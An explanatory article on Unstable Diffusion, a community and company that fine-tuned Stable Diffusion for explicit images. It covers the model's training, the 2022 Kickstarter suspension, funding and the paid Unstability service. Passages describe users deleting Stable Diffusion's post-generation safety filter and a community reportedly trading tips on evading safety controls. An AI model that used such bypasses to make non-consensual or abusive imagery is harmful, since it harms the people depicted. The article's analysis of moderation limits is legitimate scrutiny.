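# Unstable Diffusion: the explicit-image community, its models and its removal from Kickstarter

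## From the release of Stable Diffusion to an online community, August to November 2022

Unstable Diffusion began in August 2022 as an online community for making explicit pictures with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, and later became a company with a paid image service. People remember it mainly because Kickstarter suspended its crowdfunding campaign in December 2022. The group could exist because Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download, run and alter its trained parameters (the "weights").

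Stability AI, a startup in London, released Stable Diffusion together with the company RunwayML, LMU Munich, and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*. Its best-known rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, ran only on OpenAI's own computers. Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so a good gaming PC could run it. The licence allowed commercial use and made whoever ran the model responsible for using it legally and ethically.

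### From noise to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that Stable Diffusion follows. Training starts from an image $x$ with a caption $y$. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, which keeps what a viewer would notice and drops most imperceptible detail. At a downsampling factor of 8, one of the settings tested, a 512 by 512 image shrinks to a 64 by 64 grid. Working on the smaller grid reduces the computation the method needs.

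The training program then spoils the grid on purpose. It picks a random step $t$ between 1 and some maximum $T$, draws random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = a_t z + b_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $a_t$ shrinks and $b_t$ grows, so that $z_1$ is almost clean and $z_T$ is almost pure noise. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, receives the noisy grid, the step number and the caption, which a text encoder $\tau_\theta$ has turned into a list of vectors. The network has to predict the noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, captions, noise and steps:

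$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Training with this formula teaches the network what pictures look like, because it needs to know this to tell noise from picture. When the noise is heavy, the caption is nearly the only clue to what the picture shows. A network that connects the words "red bus" with the shape and colour of red buses makes smaller errors, so training leads it to form that connection.

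To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards, starting from random noise and a user's prompt. The network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a portion of it. This cycle repeats 25 to 1,000 times in the diffusion models that Rombach and colleagues describe. A decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

To make images follow the prompt more closely, the developers withheld the caption from 10% of the training examples for version 1.4, the publicly released version, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. The network therefore learned to predict noise both with and without a caption. At each step of generating an image, the program can make both predictions and exaggerate the difference between them, which strengthens the prompt's effect.

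### Why bodies came out badly, and why fine-tuning helped

The training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues built it from a public web archive, keeping only images that an automatic comparison showed to match their captions closely enough (*LAION-5B*, 2022). They kept pornographic images but tagged them so that each user could decide what to do with them, and strongly recommended using the collection only for academic research. Stable Diffusion's developers used the English-language part and two selections from the collection, one of high-resolution images and one of images that a program had scored as attractive.

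About 3% of the whole collection was tagged NSFW ("not safe for work", here meaning nude or sexually explicit). *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the blog post that announced the collection, gives a more precise figure of 2.9% for the 2.3 billion images with English captions, or some 67 million pictures. This counts every image that LAION's detector rated more likely than not to be unsafe. The figure is uncertain. The detector was right 96% of the time on a test set of 3,000 hand-labelled images, half of them unsafe, but if it wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless images, about a third of the 2.9% would be mistakes. The developers also finished training on the attractive images, where the share may have been different.

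Still, a small share matters, because the training objective is an average. If a fraction $p$ of the images is explicit, the total error splits into two parts:

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{other}} + p\,L_{\text{explicit}}$$

If the two errors start out about equal and $p = 0.029$, halving the error on explicit images lowers the total error about as much as cutting the error on all other images by 1.5%. Rendering nude bodies accurately would therefore have lowered the total only slightly, and users who asked for them got poor anatomy.

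The model drew explicit bodies badly partly because it had few examples of them, but bodies in general were also hard for it to draw. Early versions were notorious for botching hands, which are common in web photographs. In December 2022, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) still listed "poorly drawn hands", "disfigured" and "deformed" among the things to avoid in a sample prompt for an ordinary portrait.

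Fine-tuning addresses that handicap by training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples, with the same objective as before. Each step still adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, but the error is now averaged over the new images. If every new image is explicit, $p$ rises from 0.029 to 1, and every step trains the model to draw such images and to associate them with the words in their captions. The base model (the general model being fine-tuned) already handles light, skin and perspective, so the new set can be tiny compared with the original. However, the new average contains no penalty for getting worse at landscapes, and a model trained too long on a narrow set can lose some of its range.

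Fine-tuning was not unusual in 2022. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was itself fine-tuned from the weights of version 1.2, over 225,000 further training steps. Fine-tuning could also be done with far fewer images. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that autumn, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew pointed out that an easy-to-use tool called DreamBooth could teach the model a particular subject from three to five pictures. That subject could be a specific person, so the technique that improved the model's anatomy in general also made it easy to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real, identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent.

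### A filter that users could switch off

Stability AI shipped Stable Diffusion with a safety filter, on by default, that checked images and blocked forbidden ones. According to model card text on Hugging Face, the site that distributed the weights, the filter compared finished images with a fixed list of NSFW concepts, which its makers hid to make it harder to reverse-engineer.

Hiding the list did little good, because users could remove the filter instead of fooling it. The filter was a separate step that ran after the model had finished the picture, so anyone running the software at home could delete it without affecting the model. Stability AI itself told users that they could readily adjust the filter's settings. In a hosted service, the same filter is a real obstacle, because the model runs on the operator's computers and users can't change the code. The Decoder wrote that people could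 use Stable Diffusion online for a fee with content filters, or at home for free without them.

Stability AI also failed to control who got the weights. It had planned to give them out on 22 August 2022 to people who signed up and explained what they wanted them for. Someone leaked them a few days earlier, Casper and colleagues write, and by September Hugging Face was letting anyone use the model without signing up, through an interface with a built-in filter.

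### Reddit, then Discord

Users began making explicit pictures as soon as Stable Diffusion was released, and they set up Reddit forums for them. The group began on one of these, r/unstablediffusion. *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022), on the blog Waxy.org, reported that Reddit banned that forum two days after the release, along with r/stablediffusionnsfw and r/porndiffusion.

Reddit cited its rule against posting sexually explicit media of someone without their consent. The blog presumed that a rush of fake nudes of famous actresses and singers had led to the bans. That is consistent with Fortune (2023), which later reported that most of the pornography made with the model that summer showed adults but that it was often non-consensual, as with nude pictures modelled on celebrities. It is harder to tell how much of the material on r/unstablediffusion was non-consensual, because banning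 the forum removed all its posts, including those that broke no rule.

Reddit was also closing forums more readily that year. Gizmodo reported that Reddit had reworded its rule and counted a 473% increase in forums removed for non-consensual material, even though the individual posts and comments it deleted fell from more than 187,000 in 2021 to just under 174,000. Reddit still allowed explicit AI art as such. The rules of r/StableDiffusion, a forum for open-source image generation, came to ban sexual content and direct people who wanted it to r/unstable_diffusion, whose name differs from the banned forum's by one underscore.

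The group continued on Discord, a chat platform where anyone can set up a "server" with its own channels and moderators. It attracted press attention in its first months, and WIRED interviewed a moderator in 2022 for "This Uncensored AI Art Tool Can Generate Fantasies—and Nightmares". The group said its aim was artistic freedom. In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, a moderator of the Discord server complained that the restrictions of Stability AI, OpenAI and Midjourney (another image service) kept their systems from becoming useful tools for artists. "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything," the moderator said.

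The comparison works well enough for invented figures but much less well for real people, because someone with no training can't use a brush to paint a convincing nude of a classmate from a handful of photographs.

Gupta (2022), in *Unstable Diffusion*, took a darker view of the server, describing it as a place where malicious users met and improved their skills. He wrote that people traded tips on getting round safety controls and on saving their pictures and models in case of a ban. Gupta, who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, had studied Reddit communities but not the Discord server, so his column is better evidence about the scene around the group than about its members. He also argued that a model attached to a chat server is easier to use than a model alone, and that people who see each other's results quickly get better at prompting, whatever they are trying to make.

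### Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0, this time using LAION's own NSFW detector to remove explicit images before training. The model card for the follow-up version 2.1, in a copy hosted by Microsoft, still gives the cut-off as a score of 0.1 and calls it conservative. The estimate of 2.9% had counted images that scored above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.1 removes every image that the detector rates as having at least a one in ten chance of being unsafe, which is bound to include many harmless pictures of people.

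Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, told Discord users his reason was that an open model could not have both children and explicit content, so one had to be removed. Meyer (2022) reported the same choice in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*. Mostaque's tone had been quite different in an interview around the August release, when he called OpenAI's precautions "paternalistic" and said that the benefits of such models far outweighed the harm.

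The argument rests on the ability of these models to combine concepts. A model that has learned about astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut on a horse without having been trained on such a picture. Similarly, a model that has learned what children look like and what sex looks like can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if its training data contains none. Researchers found in 2023 that LAION-5B did contain links to some. A hosted service can refuse a prompt, but Stability AI could not do so once people had downloaded the model, so the training data was the last place where it could act.

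Many users called the filtering censorship. According to The Decoder, Mostaque replied that people who wanted explicit content could fine-tune the model to restore it, and that no critic had given an intelligible reason for publishing a model trained on both explicit images and images of children. The first reply is hard to reconcile with his own argument, because version 2.0 was still trained on images of children, and anyone who fine-tuned it on pornography would recreate the combination he wanted to prevent. The filtering did keep Stability AI from distributing that combination itself, and most people never fine-tune a model, but one person who does can publish the result for everyone else. One user quoted by Creative Bloq told the others not to panic, since nude celebrities would be back soon.

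Some users were also angry that version 2.0 was worse at drawing celebrities and imitating named artists, and suspected that Stability AI had purged those images too. Mostaque denied it. The developers had replaced the text encoder, the component written $\tau_\theta$ above, which in version 1 was OpenAI's CLIP. "[CLIP] was great, but nobody knew what was in it," Mostaque said, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. OpenAI's encoder had learned from many pictures of celebrities and artists, and its replacement, trained on LAION's public data, had not. Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits also played a part.

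Stability AI loosened its filtering in version 2.1, released on 7 December. The company credited the earlier, stricter dataset with better architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but did not list people among the improvements.

Unstable Diffusion's members could still download and use the old weights after version 2.0 came out. But if Stability AI trained each new base model without explicit images, the group would have to add them back by fine-tuning every time, starting from a model less able to depict bodies than the first one. It decided to pay for its own base model instead of relying on Stability AI's, and by the end of November it was planning a Kickstarter campaign to raise the money.

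## The Kickstarter campaign, its suspension and the search for other money

The campaign opened on 9 December 2022, two days after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.1, and Kickstarter suspended it on 21 December, according to Business Insider's *An AI porn lobby group had its fundraising campaign booted off Kickstarter*. The group had asked for $25,000, according to GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter*. CBR's *Kickstarter Bans Project Involving AI-Generated Art* reported that 867 backers pledged $56,177, an average of about $65 each. Kickstarter charges backers only if a campaign ends successfully, so the group received none of this money.

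### The pitch

On its campaign page, Unstable Diffusion called itself a grassroots effort "to reject the limiting rules of corporate AI companies". According to Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]*, it promised open-source models that a billion people could use to make art, and compared the result to the invention of the printing press. It complained that the last company to publish such models had given in to investors and released "a heavily neutered version", which must mean Stability AI and Stable Diffusion 2.0.

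Kotaku's writer noticed how carefully the group avoided saying what its models were for. In the passages the press quoted, the plainest hint is the promise of a model that "can better handle human anatomy". Anyone who had followed the row over Stable Diffusion 2.0 could guess that this meant explicit images. But Stable Diffusion was also bad at hands, and some backers may have wanted only better portraits, so not all 867 were necessarily paying for pornography.

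The group said that $25,000 would let it train a new model on 75 million images. These would be about 25 million anime and cosplay pictures, 25 million pieces of art from the art-sharing sites ArtStation, DeviantArt and Behance, and 25 million photographs. The quoted plan includes no source for the photographs or for the cosplay pictures, which also show real people.

Unstable Diffusion's ethics guidelines added that it planned to exclude all images of children from the training data, to rule out abuse "using our API" (an interface through which other programs can use a model on the operator's computers). Stability AI had done the opposite, keeping images of children and removing explicit content. Unstable Diffusion's stated reason applied only to its own hosted service, but it was pitching open-source models that people could run anywhere.

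### What the money could have bought

Stable Diffusion's model card gives the training time as 150,000 hours on A100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Rental prices varied, so take $4 an hour as an illustrative round figure for 2022. The goal and the pledges would then have bought:

$$\frac{\$25{,}000}{\$4} = 6{,}250 \text{ hours} \qquad\qquad \frac{\$56{,}177}{\$4} \approx 14{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

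At that price, the $25,000 goal would have bought about 4% of Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours of training time, and the pledges about 9%. Even at $1 an hour, the pledges would have covered little more than a third of it. Repeating the whole training for $25,000 would have required chips at 17 cents an hour. These figures exclude wages, storage and failed runs.

Fine-tuning is a different matter. The 75 million images amount to about 3.3% of the 2.3 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B. If Stable Diffusion's training was roughly equivalent to one pass through those 2.3 billion, then one pass through the group's images would have taken about

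$$0.033 \times 150{,}000 \approx 5{,}000 \text{ hours,}$$

or $20,000 at the same price. This is crude, because Stable Diffusion's developers went over their favoured images repeatedly. Still, it makes the group's claim about its $25,000 believable, provided that it started from a model someone else had already trained. A network starting from random parameters would have had about a thirtieth of Stable Diffusion's training.

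The campaign could have paid for a heavily fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, which the group could then have used as a base model for further versions. The group would still have depended on Stability AI, because it would have had to start from weights that the company had published. Those weights came from training that included pictures of children, and leaving such pictures out of the group's own 75 million would not have changed that.

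### Consent to training and consent to being shown

Artists began to object within a day. On 10 December the concept artist Karla Ortiz asked Kickstarter on Twitter whether it would really allow a project whose "main sales pitch is that folks can steal from Greg Rutkowski", as Game World Observer (2022) reported. Rutkowski is a fantasy illustrator whose name many users put in their prompts to get pictures in his style.

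Carter (2022), in *Kickstarter shares policy for campaigns featuring "tricky" AI artwork*, wrote that the complaint was about the project reportedly using models built primarily on Rutkowski's work. That can't be literally right, since one illustrator's pictures would be a tiny part of 75 million. The complaint makes more sense if it was about imitation. Version 2.0 had made it harder to copy named artists, and a group that promised to undo its damage was in effect offering to make copying them easier again.

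The wider objection was that the group planned to train on other people's work without their consent. It had named ArtStation as a source. Artists post portfolios there to be seen and perhaps hired, which does not mean they agree to let a company train a model on their work. The site's users were protesting against AI images that same month. Carter writes that a few days before the suspension, ArtStation said artists would be able to tag their work to show whether AI researchers could use it. None of the passages quoted in the press mentions asking the artists for permission.

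Tabletop gamers, who buy a good deal of fantasy art, argued about whether AI art harms artists in darjr's forum thread *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*. One wrote that AI art takes from artists who could otherwise be paid, and that it would be different if companies hired artists to make the training images, or credited and paid the people whose work they used. Another replied that nobody who asks a model for a dragon in the style of Keith Parkinson, a well-known fantasy painter, was ever going to hire Parkinson, and that at most they would have paid an unknown imitator next to nothing. This is probably true of Parkinson, but artists who earn less would still lose work. People can also reasonably object to the use of their work even when they lose no sales.

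Ortiz also called the project's pornography "potentially non consensual", and the cartoonist Sarah Andersen raised the same concern the next day. According to Kotaku Australia, she accused Kickstarter of "blatant theft" by proxy and of funding a tool that "can create abusive content such as nonconsensual pornography". This concern is about the consent of the people depicted. If the group had licensed all 75 million of its images from willing artists, it would have answered the charge of theft, but someone could still have used the finished model to make nonconsensual intimate images.

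Andersen wrote only that the tool could make such images, and the group did not offer them in the quoted pitch. But the group was raising money to improve the ability needed to make NCII, in models it planned to give away.

On the day of the suspension, Arman Chaudhry, Unstable Diffusion's chief executive, told Business Insider that the group was disappointed by "Kickstarter's capitulation to a loud subset of artists" and would keep "defending the freedom to create". He said it would use supporters' money to challenge artists who were lobbying to make all AI art illegal. In these posts, Ortiz and Andersen had asked only that Kickstarter stop helping one project. Chaudhry's statement did not address either of the two reasons they gave.

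The phrase has a serious argument behind it, since adults have a strong claim to make erotic pictures of invented people without a company's permission. That claim does not cover training a model on a stranger's paintings or making fake nude pictures of a stranger.

### What Kickstarter said, and what others inferred

Kickstarter never explained publicly why it suspended the campaign. In the notice to backers that darjr posted, its Trust and Safety team wrote that it had cancelled the recipient's $30 pledge. The team said Kickstarter suspends projects only on strong evidence of misrepresentation or another breach of "the letter or spirit" of its rules, though it may also suspend them over intellectual property disputes. It did not say which reason applied and said it does not comment further on suspensions. A representative also declined to discuss the case with Business Insider, but said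 Kickstarter had not banned all AI art.

That day Everette Taylor, Kickstarter's chief executive, published a statement, Kickstarter's *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*. He said that Kickstarter would always be on the side of "creative work and the humans behind that work", and set out two questions that it was considering:

- Does a project copy or mimic an artist's work? Taylor extended this beyond plain copyright claims to images in the training data of the AI software a project uses, if their creators had not known or consented.
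- Does a project exploit a community or put anyone at risk of harm? Here he said that Kickstarter had to consider the intention behind a project, "sometimes beyond their purpose as stated on our platform".

Taylor did not mention pornography or Unstable Diffusion, but his questions match the two complaints that Ortiz and Andersen had made ten days earlier, and he said that Kickstarter had spent several days reading feedback. His remark about unstated purposes also fits the campaign, which avoided saying what it was for. Kotaku thought, with good reason, that the mentions of harm seemed to address criticism of this project in particular. The artists' complaints are the most likely reason for the suspension.

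Some outlets claimed more than the evidence supported. GAMINGbible wrote that Kickstarter had shut the project down because of new rules, though Taylor had published questions for discussion and said that Kickstarter did not "have all the answers". According to *Kickstarter Boots AI-Generated Art Projects*, the platform would no longer allow any projects for AI-generated images, but a Kickstarter representative denied this.

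Kickstarter may also have suspended the campaign over pornography. Wargamer's *Major TTRPG marketplace Kickstarter bans lewd content in confusing new rules* reports that Kickstarter's list of prohibited items included "pornographic content" before May 2026. The report does not establish how the rule was worded in December 2022, or whether Kickstarter would have applied it to software that makes pornography. If the ban did apply, Kickstarter had a simpler ground for suspension than the ones Taylor discussed, but chose not to mention it.

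### Would the campaign have passed the later rules?

Eight months later, Kickstarter made a rule based on Taylor's first question. From 29 August 2023, *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) required anyone raising money to develop AI technology to disclose what data they would use and how its sources handled consent and credit. If a source had no way of managing consent, such as letting people opt in or out, Kickstarter was "unlikely to allow the project". Its moderators would review each submission by hand. The policy did not apply to projects submitted before it took effect.

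Unstable Diffusion's plan would probably have failed to meet the rule. The group would have had to say where its photographs and its anime and cosplay pictures came from, and its published description did not. ArtStation's tags might have satisfied the rule for pictures from that site, if the group had respected them. A strict moderator could also have rejected any project built on Stable Diffusion, as this one would have been, because the model was trained on pictures from LAION-5B, which LAION had built without first asking the people who made or appeared in them.

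Even so, the policy required less than the artists had demanded. A data source could pass if it let people opt out, which left artists to discover that someone was using their work and to object. The policy also had no test for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A group with fully licensed data could have met the policy's consent terms while building a model that anyone could use to make explicit images of a real person, and Kickstarter would have had to rely on its other rules to reject the project.

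It is unclear whether the consent test still stands. Kickstarter rewrote its rules in May 2026, and Graphic Policy's *Kickstarter Attacks Adult Comics While Updating its Rules* (2026), a hostile article, reprints the old and new versions in full. The new rules took a different approach to AI. They required creators to be transparent about it and banned its "excessive" use, meaning projects with little or no human thought or involvement. Creators also had to have the rights to all materials in a project, though it is debatable whether a trained model "contains" the images it was trained on.

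The same rewrite introduced a long list of banned sexual content, which angered makers of adult comics. Kickstarter withdrew the list about a week later. In *An Apology*, it said it had written the list mainly to match the requirements of Stripe, its payment processor, and was going back to its earlier, shorter ban on pornography and illegal content. The apology did not mention the AI rules.

Kickstarter's current help page, *Can I use AI-generated content in my project?*, requires disclosure and forbids projects in which AI output makes up most of the work. It says that projects building AI technology face a few additional requirements, but the ones it lists cover romantic or child-focused AI companions and working prototypes, not consent in training data. However, Kickstarter left its posts setting out the consent test online after the May rewrite and does not seem to have announced the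 test's repeal.

A campaign like the 2022 one would now face two other obstacles. Kickstarter requires design and technology projects to show a video of a real prototype, which would be difficult for a group still raising money to train its model. Kickstarter also still bans pornography, so the group would have to be at least as guarded about explicit content as it was before.

### Donations through Stripe

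After the suspension, the group changed its website so that supporters could give money directly. Chaudhry told Business Insider that the group had already raised $30,000 in what he called "pre-donations" and would launch a new funding campaign on 10 January 2023. If that figure was correct, the group had more than the $25,000 it had said it needed to train on 75 million images, and could go ahead without the Kickstarter money.

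The figure comes only from Chaudhry, and another account gives a lower one. Plisio's *Unstable Diffusion AI* says that donations through Stripe and income from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators by subscription, together raised "maybe $26,000". That total should be larger than Chaudhry's, because it includes an extra source of income and covers more time. Some of the "pre-donations" may have been promises that supporters did not keep, or one of the figures may be wrong. Plisio gives its figure only as an estimate, and because it sells cryptocurrency payment services, it has some interest in stories of projects that struggle with ordinary payments.

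Stripe was an odd choice for the group because its written policy barred pornography, including images of nudity or explicit sexual acts. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* (September 2023) described this policy and found that Stripe was handling payments for Mage.Space, where paying subscribers could generate sexual images of celebrities by typing in their names. Stripe did not answer the reporter's questions. The ban evidently did not keep AI pornography businesses off Stripe, at least for a time, and a group collecting donations to develop software would have been harder to spot than a site selling explicit pictures.

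Plisio compares the Kickstarter suspension to the loss of card payments in May 2025 at Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The comparison is weak because Kickstarter said nothing about payments in 2022, and in its 2026 apology it described Stripe's suspensions of campaigns that Kickstarter had approved as a problem that had grown over the previous several months.

### Patreon

Some accounts say Patreon dropped the group, but Plisio describes a page that opened in September 2022, before the Kickstarter campaign, and was still earning money in April 2026. Without a dated notice of removal from Patreon or the group, it is unclear whether Patreon ever removed the page. Both accounts could be right if Patreon removed it and later let the group return.

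Patreon's rules make a page that was active in 2026 surprising, but not impossible. In March 2024 Patreon stopped supporting AI "generators, tools, or software focused on the creation of sexually explicit imagery", according to its *Mid-year 2024 developments from the Policy Team* (2024). It attributed the change to new guidelines from the credit card networks. That wording clearly covers a service that exists to make explicit pictures, so from then on Patreon had a clear reason to remove a page that funded one.

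Patreon has different rules for pictures. On pages marked for adults, it allows AI-generated images of people if they are drawn or animated, but allows lifelike images only if they depict real people who have documented their consent. The group could therefore have kept a Patreon page that offered illustrations to subscribers while it ran its image generator elsewhere.

A page staying up on Patreon also doesn't mean that the company approved of it. 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon* describes sellers of nonconsensual intimate images who kept their Patreon pages looking harmless and used Telegram, a messaging app, to advertise what they really sold. One earned enough to quit a day job. Patreon removed that seller's page and two others only after the reporter asked about them.

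## The paid image service, its models and its filters, 2023 to 2026

The group earned little from Patreon. According to Plisio, its page brought in about $2,500 a month at its peak in late 2022, and $1,998 a month from 149 patrons in April 2026. The group's main business became Unstability, a website it launched in 2023. A visitor types a description and picks a style, and a model running on the company's computers generates the image.

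### Prices and usage

According to It's FOSS's *Stable Diffusion vs Unstable Diffusion*, users sign in with a Discord or Google account and can make some pictures for free. Each picture uses one credit. "Slow" credits renew daily, while "fast" credits, which cut the waiting time by half or more, come mainly with a subscription. The table combines descriptions of the plans from It's FOSS, Plisio and *Unstability*, a listing by the software vendor VideoSDK.

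| Plan | Price a month | Slow credits a day | Fast credits a month | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 52 | None (12 on signing up) | No |
| Basic | $14.99 | 150 | 1,000 | Disputed, probably not |
| Premium | $29.99 | Unlimited | 3,000 | Yes |
| Pro | $59.99 | Unlimited | 6,000 | Yes |

The dispute over the Basic plan comes from VideoSDK, which lists commercial use as part of that plan but says further down the same page that only Premium and Pro subscribers get it. The Pro plan's other selling point is privacy. It's FOSS writes that the company won't train on Pro subscribers' data, which implies that it may train on other users' data.

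Arman Chaudhry, the chief executive, said in 2023 that users were making more than 500,000 images a day. The figure is his alone, but it isn't absurd: about 9,600 people using up a free allowance of 52 would reach it. It would have been expensive, though. Plisio gives six to eight seconds per image for the default model. If a chip makes one image at a time, the daily load works out at

$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 7 \text{ seconds}}{86{,}400 \text{ seconds in a day}} \approx 40 \text{ chips running day and night.}$$

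Even at $1 an hour each, the chips would cost about $29,000 a month, more than ten times the income from Patreon. The website It's FOSS reports that the project runs purely on Patreon donations, which can't be right if Chaudhry's figure is even roughly correct. About 2,000 Basic subscribers would have covered the bill, but the service's subscription income is not public.

### The company and its data

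Plisio names the parent company as Equilibrium AI and its public faces as Chaudhry and a co-administrator called AshleyEvelyn. NeuronFeed, a directory of AI tools, writes that the company does not verifiably disclose its founding year, headquarters, leadership or outside funding. Someone who found a fake nude of themselves on the site would have trouble working out whom to sue and in which country.

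The service offers four models of its own. Merlin is the general-purpose one, Echo makes photographs and realistic portraits, Izanagi draws anime and manga, and Pan draws animals with human bodies. Plisio describes all four as fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, trained on more than 30 million adult images that volunteers selected and labelled. That is less than half of the 75 million in the Kickstarter plan. Labelling 30 million images at five seconds each would still take about 42,000 hours, or 20 people working full time for a year, so software probably did much of it.

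Dataconomy gives a different figure, 100 million images, but it also says the model uses PixelCNN++, which builds a picture one pixel at a time and is not a diffusion model, so there is little reason to trust its figure. The 30 million is more plausible, but it too comes from vendors' pages and not from a published dataset.

### One set of weights

Kotaku reported that the Kickstarter pitch had promised "open-source, community first" models. In March 2025, Unstable Diffusion's Hugging Face profile listed one downloadable model, last updated on 9 January 2023. The profile listed no public datasets and did not include Merlin, Echo, Izanagi or Pan.

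The page for Unstable Diffusion's *UnstablePhotoRealv.5* holds a 2.13-gigabyte file of weights. According to the model card on Hugging Face, volunteers from the community collected the data and the group's developers trained the model. The model is listed there under the same licence as the first release of Stable Diffusion.

The size of the file gives away which base model the group used. The first version of Stable Diffusion has about 860 million parameters in the network that predicts noise, 123 million in the text encoder and 84 million in the parts that compress and decode images. Stored at two bytes each, they take up

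$$(860 + 123 + 84) \text{ million} \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.13 \text{ GB.}$$

Version 2.0 has a larger text encoder, so the same calculation gives about 2.6 gigabytes. The group therefore almost certainly started from version 1, which Stability AI trained before it began removing explicit images.

This release only partly kept the promise. Backers had been offered a series of community models but got one photographic model to download, while the company kept its main line of models on its own computers and charged for heavier use. The release came 19 days after the suspension and one day before the date Chaudhry had given for a new funding campaign. Neither the card nor the file includes the number of images used to train the model. About two years later a user asked what the training dataset was, and a month after that the question was still marked open on Unstable Diffusion's discussion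 page.

### What the company can block

A hosted service can check a prompt for forbidden subjects before the model runs, then check the image before the user sees it, which catches some of what the first check missed. The company can also keep records, close the accounts of people who keep requesting forbidden images, and report crimes to the police. If it finds a gap in a filter, one fix covers every later request. The company can't do any of this with the weights the group released in January 2023, and it can't recall them.

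VideoSDK's list of the website's features includes no way to upload photographs of a person or train a model on them, and this limit matters more than any of these checks. If the list is complete, the site is a poor tool for making a fake nude of a classmate, because the training data probably never included captioned photographs of that person. Someone with the downloadable model could fine-tune it on such photographs to reproduce the classmate's face.

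Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down CSAM, told Fortune in 2023 that companies with closed models seemed to have been more successful at blocking misuse. He was referring to firms such as OpenAI, which control both how a model is trained and how people use it. Unstable Diffusion controls only the use of its service and its own fine-tuning, and it inherited the rest of its models' training.

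Plisio writes that the service rejects depictions of minors and of people who have not consented, checking both the prompt and the finished image. It also describes an age check that appears only when a user asks for adult material. Plisio quotes no terms of service to support this account. It says that some permissive services moderate aggressively and others mostly do not.

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* may also constrain the company, since it applies both to people who run Stability AI's weights themselves and to those who use them through another company's site. Since July 2025, according to Plisio, the policy has forbidden explicit images made with Stability AI's current models, but not with the older ones on which most AI pornography still depends. The service therefore has a reason to keep using old base models or switch to another developer's. The penalty Stability AI mentions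 is loss of access to its products and services, which would not delete model files already on someone else's computer.

NeuronFeed still listed the service as operating in June 2026. No later source reports that it has closed or confirms that it is still running as of December 2026.

### The look-alikes

In 2023 journalists who tried the service obtained pictures resembling Donald Trump and the actor Chris Hemsworth. The company blamed a bug in its filter.

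The bug explanation may well be true, though nobody outside the company could check it. But it explains only why the filter let the pictures through. The models could draw the two men because a base model trained on captioned web photographs learns famous faces, and a filter hides that ability without removing it. Trump is also about the easiest person to filter, because he is one of the most photographed people alive and his name belongs on any list of people to block.

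Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, took the view that perfect moderation is impossible. At this scale the arithmetic is on his side. If a service makes $N$ images a day, a share $p$ of the requests are for forbidden pictures, and the filters miss a share $m$ of those, then $N p m$ forbidden pictures get through each day. Take Chaudhry's 500,000 images, and suppose that one request in a thousand is abusive and that the filters miss 5% of them:

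$$500{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 25 \text{ a day,}$$

or about 9,000 a year. Both rates are invented, but realistic alternatives don't bring the answer to zero. Making the filters stricter has a price as well. If they wrongly stop 1% of legitimate requests, about 5,000 pictures a day go missing, many of them requested by people who are paying precisely to avoid being refused.

Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026), in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, note that American law separates NCII from other AI pornography by whether the picture shows an identifiable person, and that no technical specification exists for deciding this. Invented faces often resemble real people, so even with better software, whoever builds the filter has to choose how close a resemblance is too close. A company that sells uncensored pictures has a commercial reason to choose leniently.

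Hendrycks's point is still a weak defence of the company. A filter that misses 1% of abusive requests lets through a fifth as many pictures as one that misses 5%, and it is reasonable to judge a service on that difference even though neither filter is perfect.

### The pledge to leave out children

During the Kickstarter campaign, the group had pledged to keep all images of children out of its training data, so that nobody could use its service to make CSAM. The trouble is that the pledge covers only the images behind $\Delta\theta$, the change that fine-tuning makes to the base model:

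$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta\theta$$

If the group keeps its pledge, nothing in the fine-tuning update $\Delta\theta$ comes from pictures of children. The base weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ contain what the model had already learned about children, and no part of the training aims to remove it. Fine-tuning may incidentally weaken some of it, but the group has published no test of this.

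The group's fine-tuning makes the model better at generating sexual images. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, share Mostaque's worry that a model can combine what it has learned about sex with what it has learned about children. If the group's downloadable model did start from version 1, its base had learned about both.

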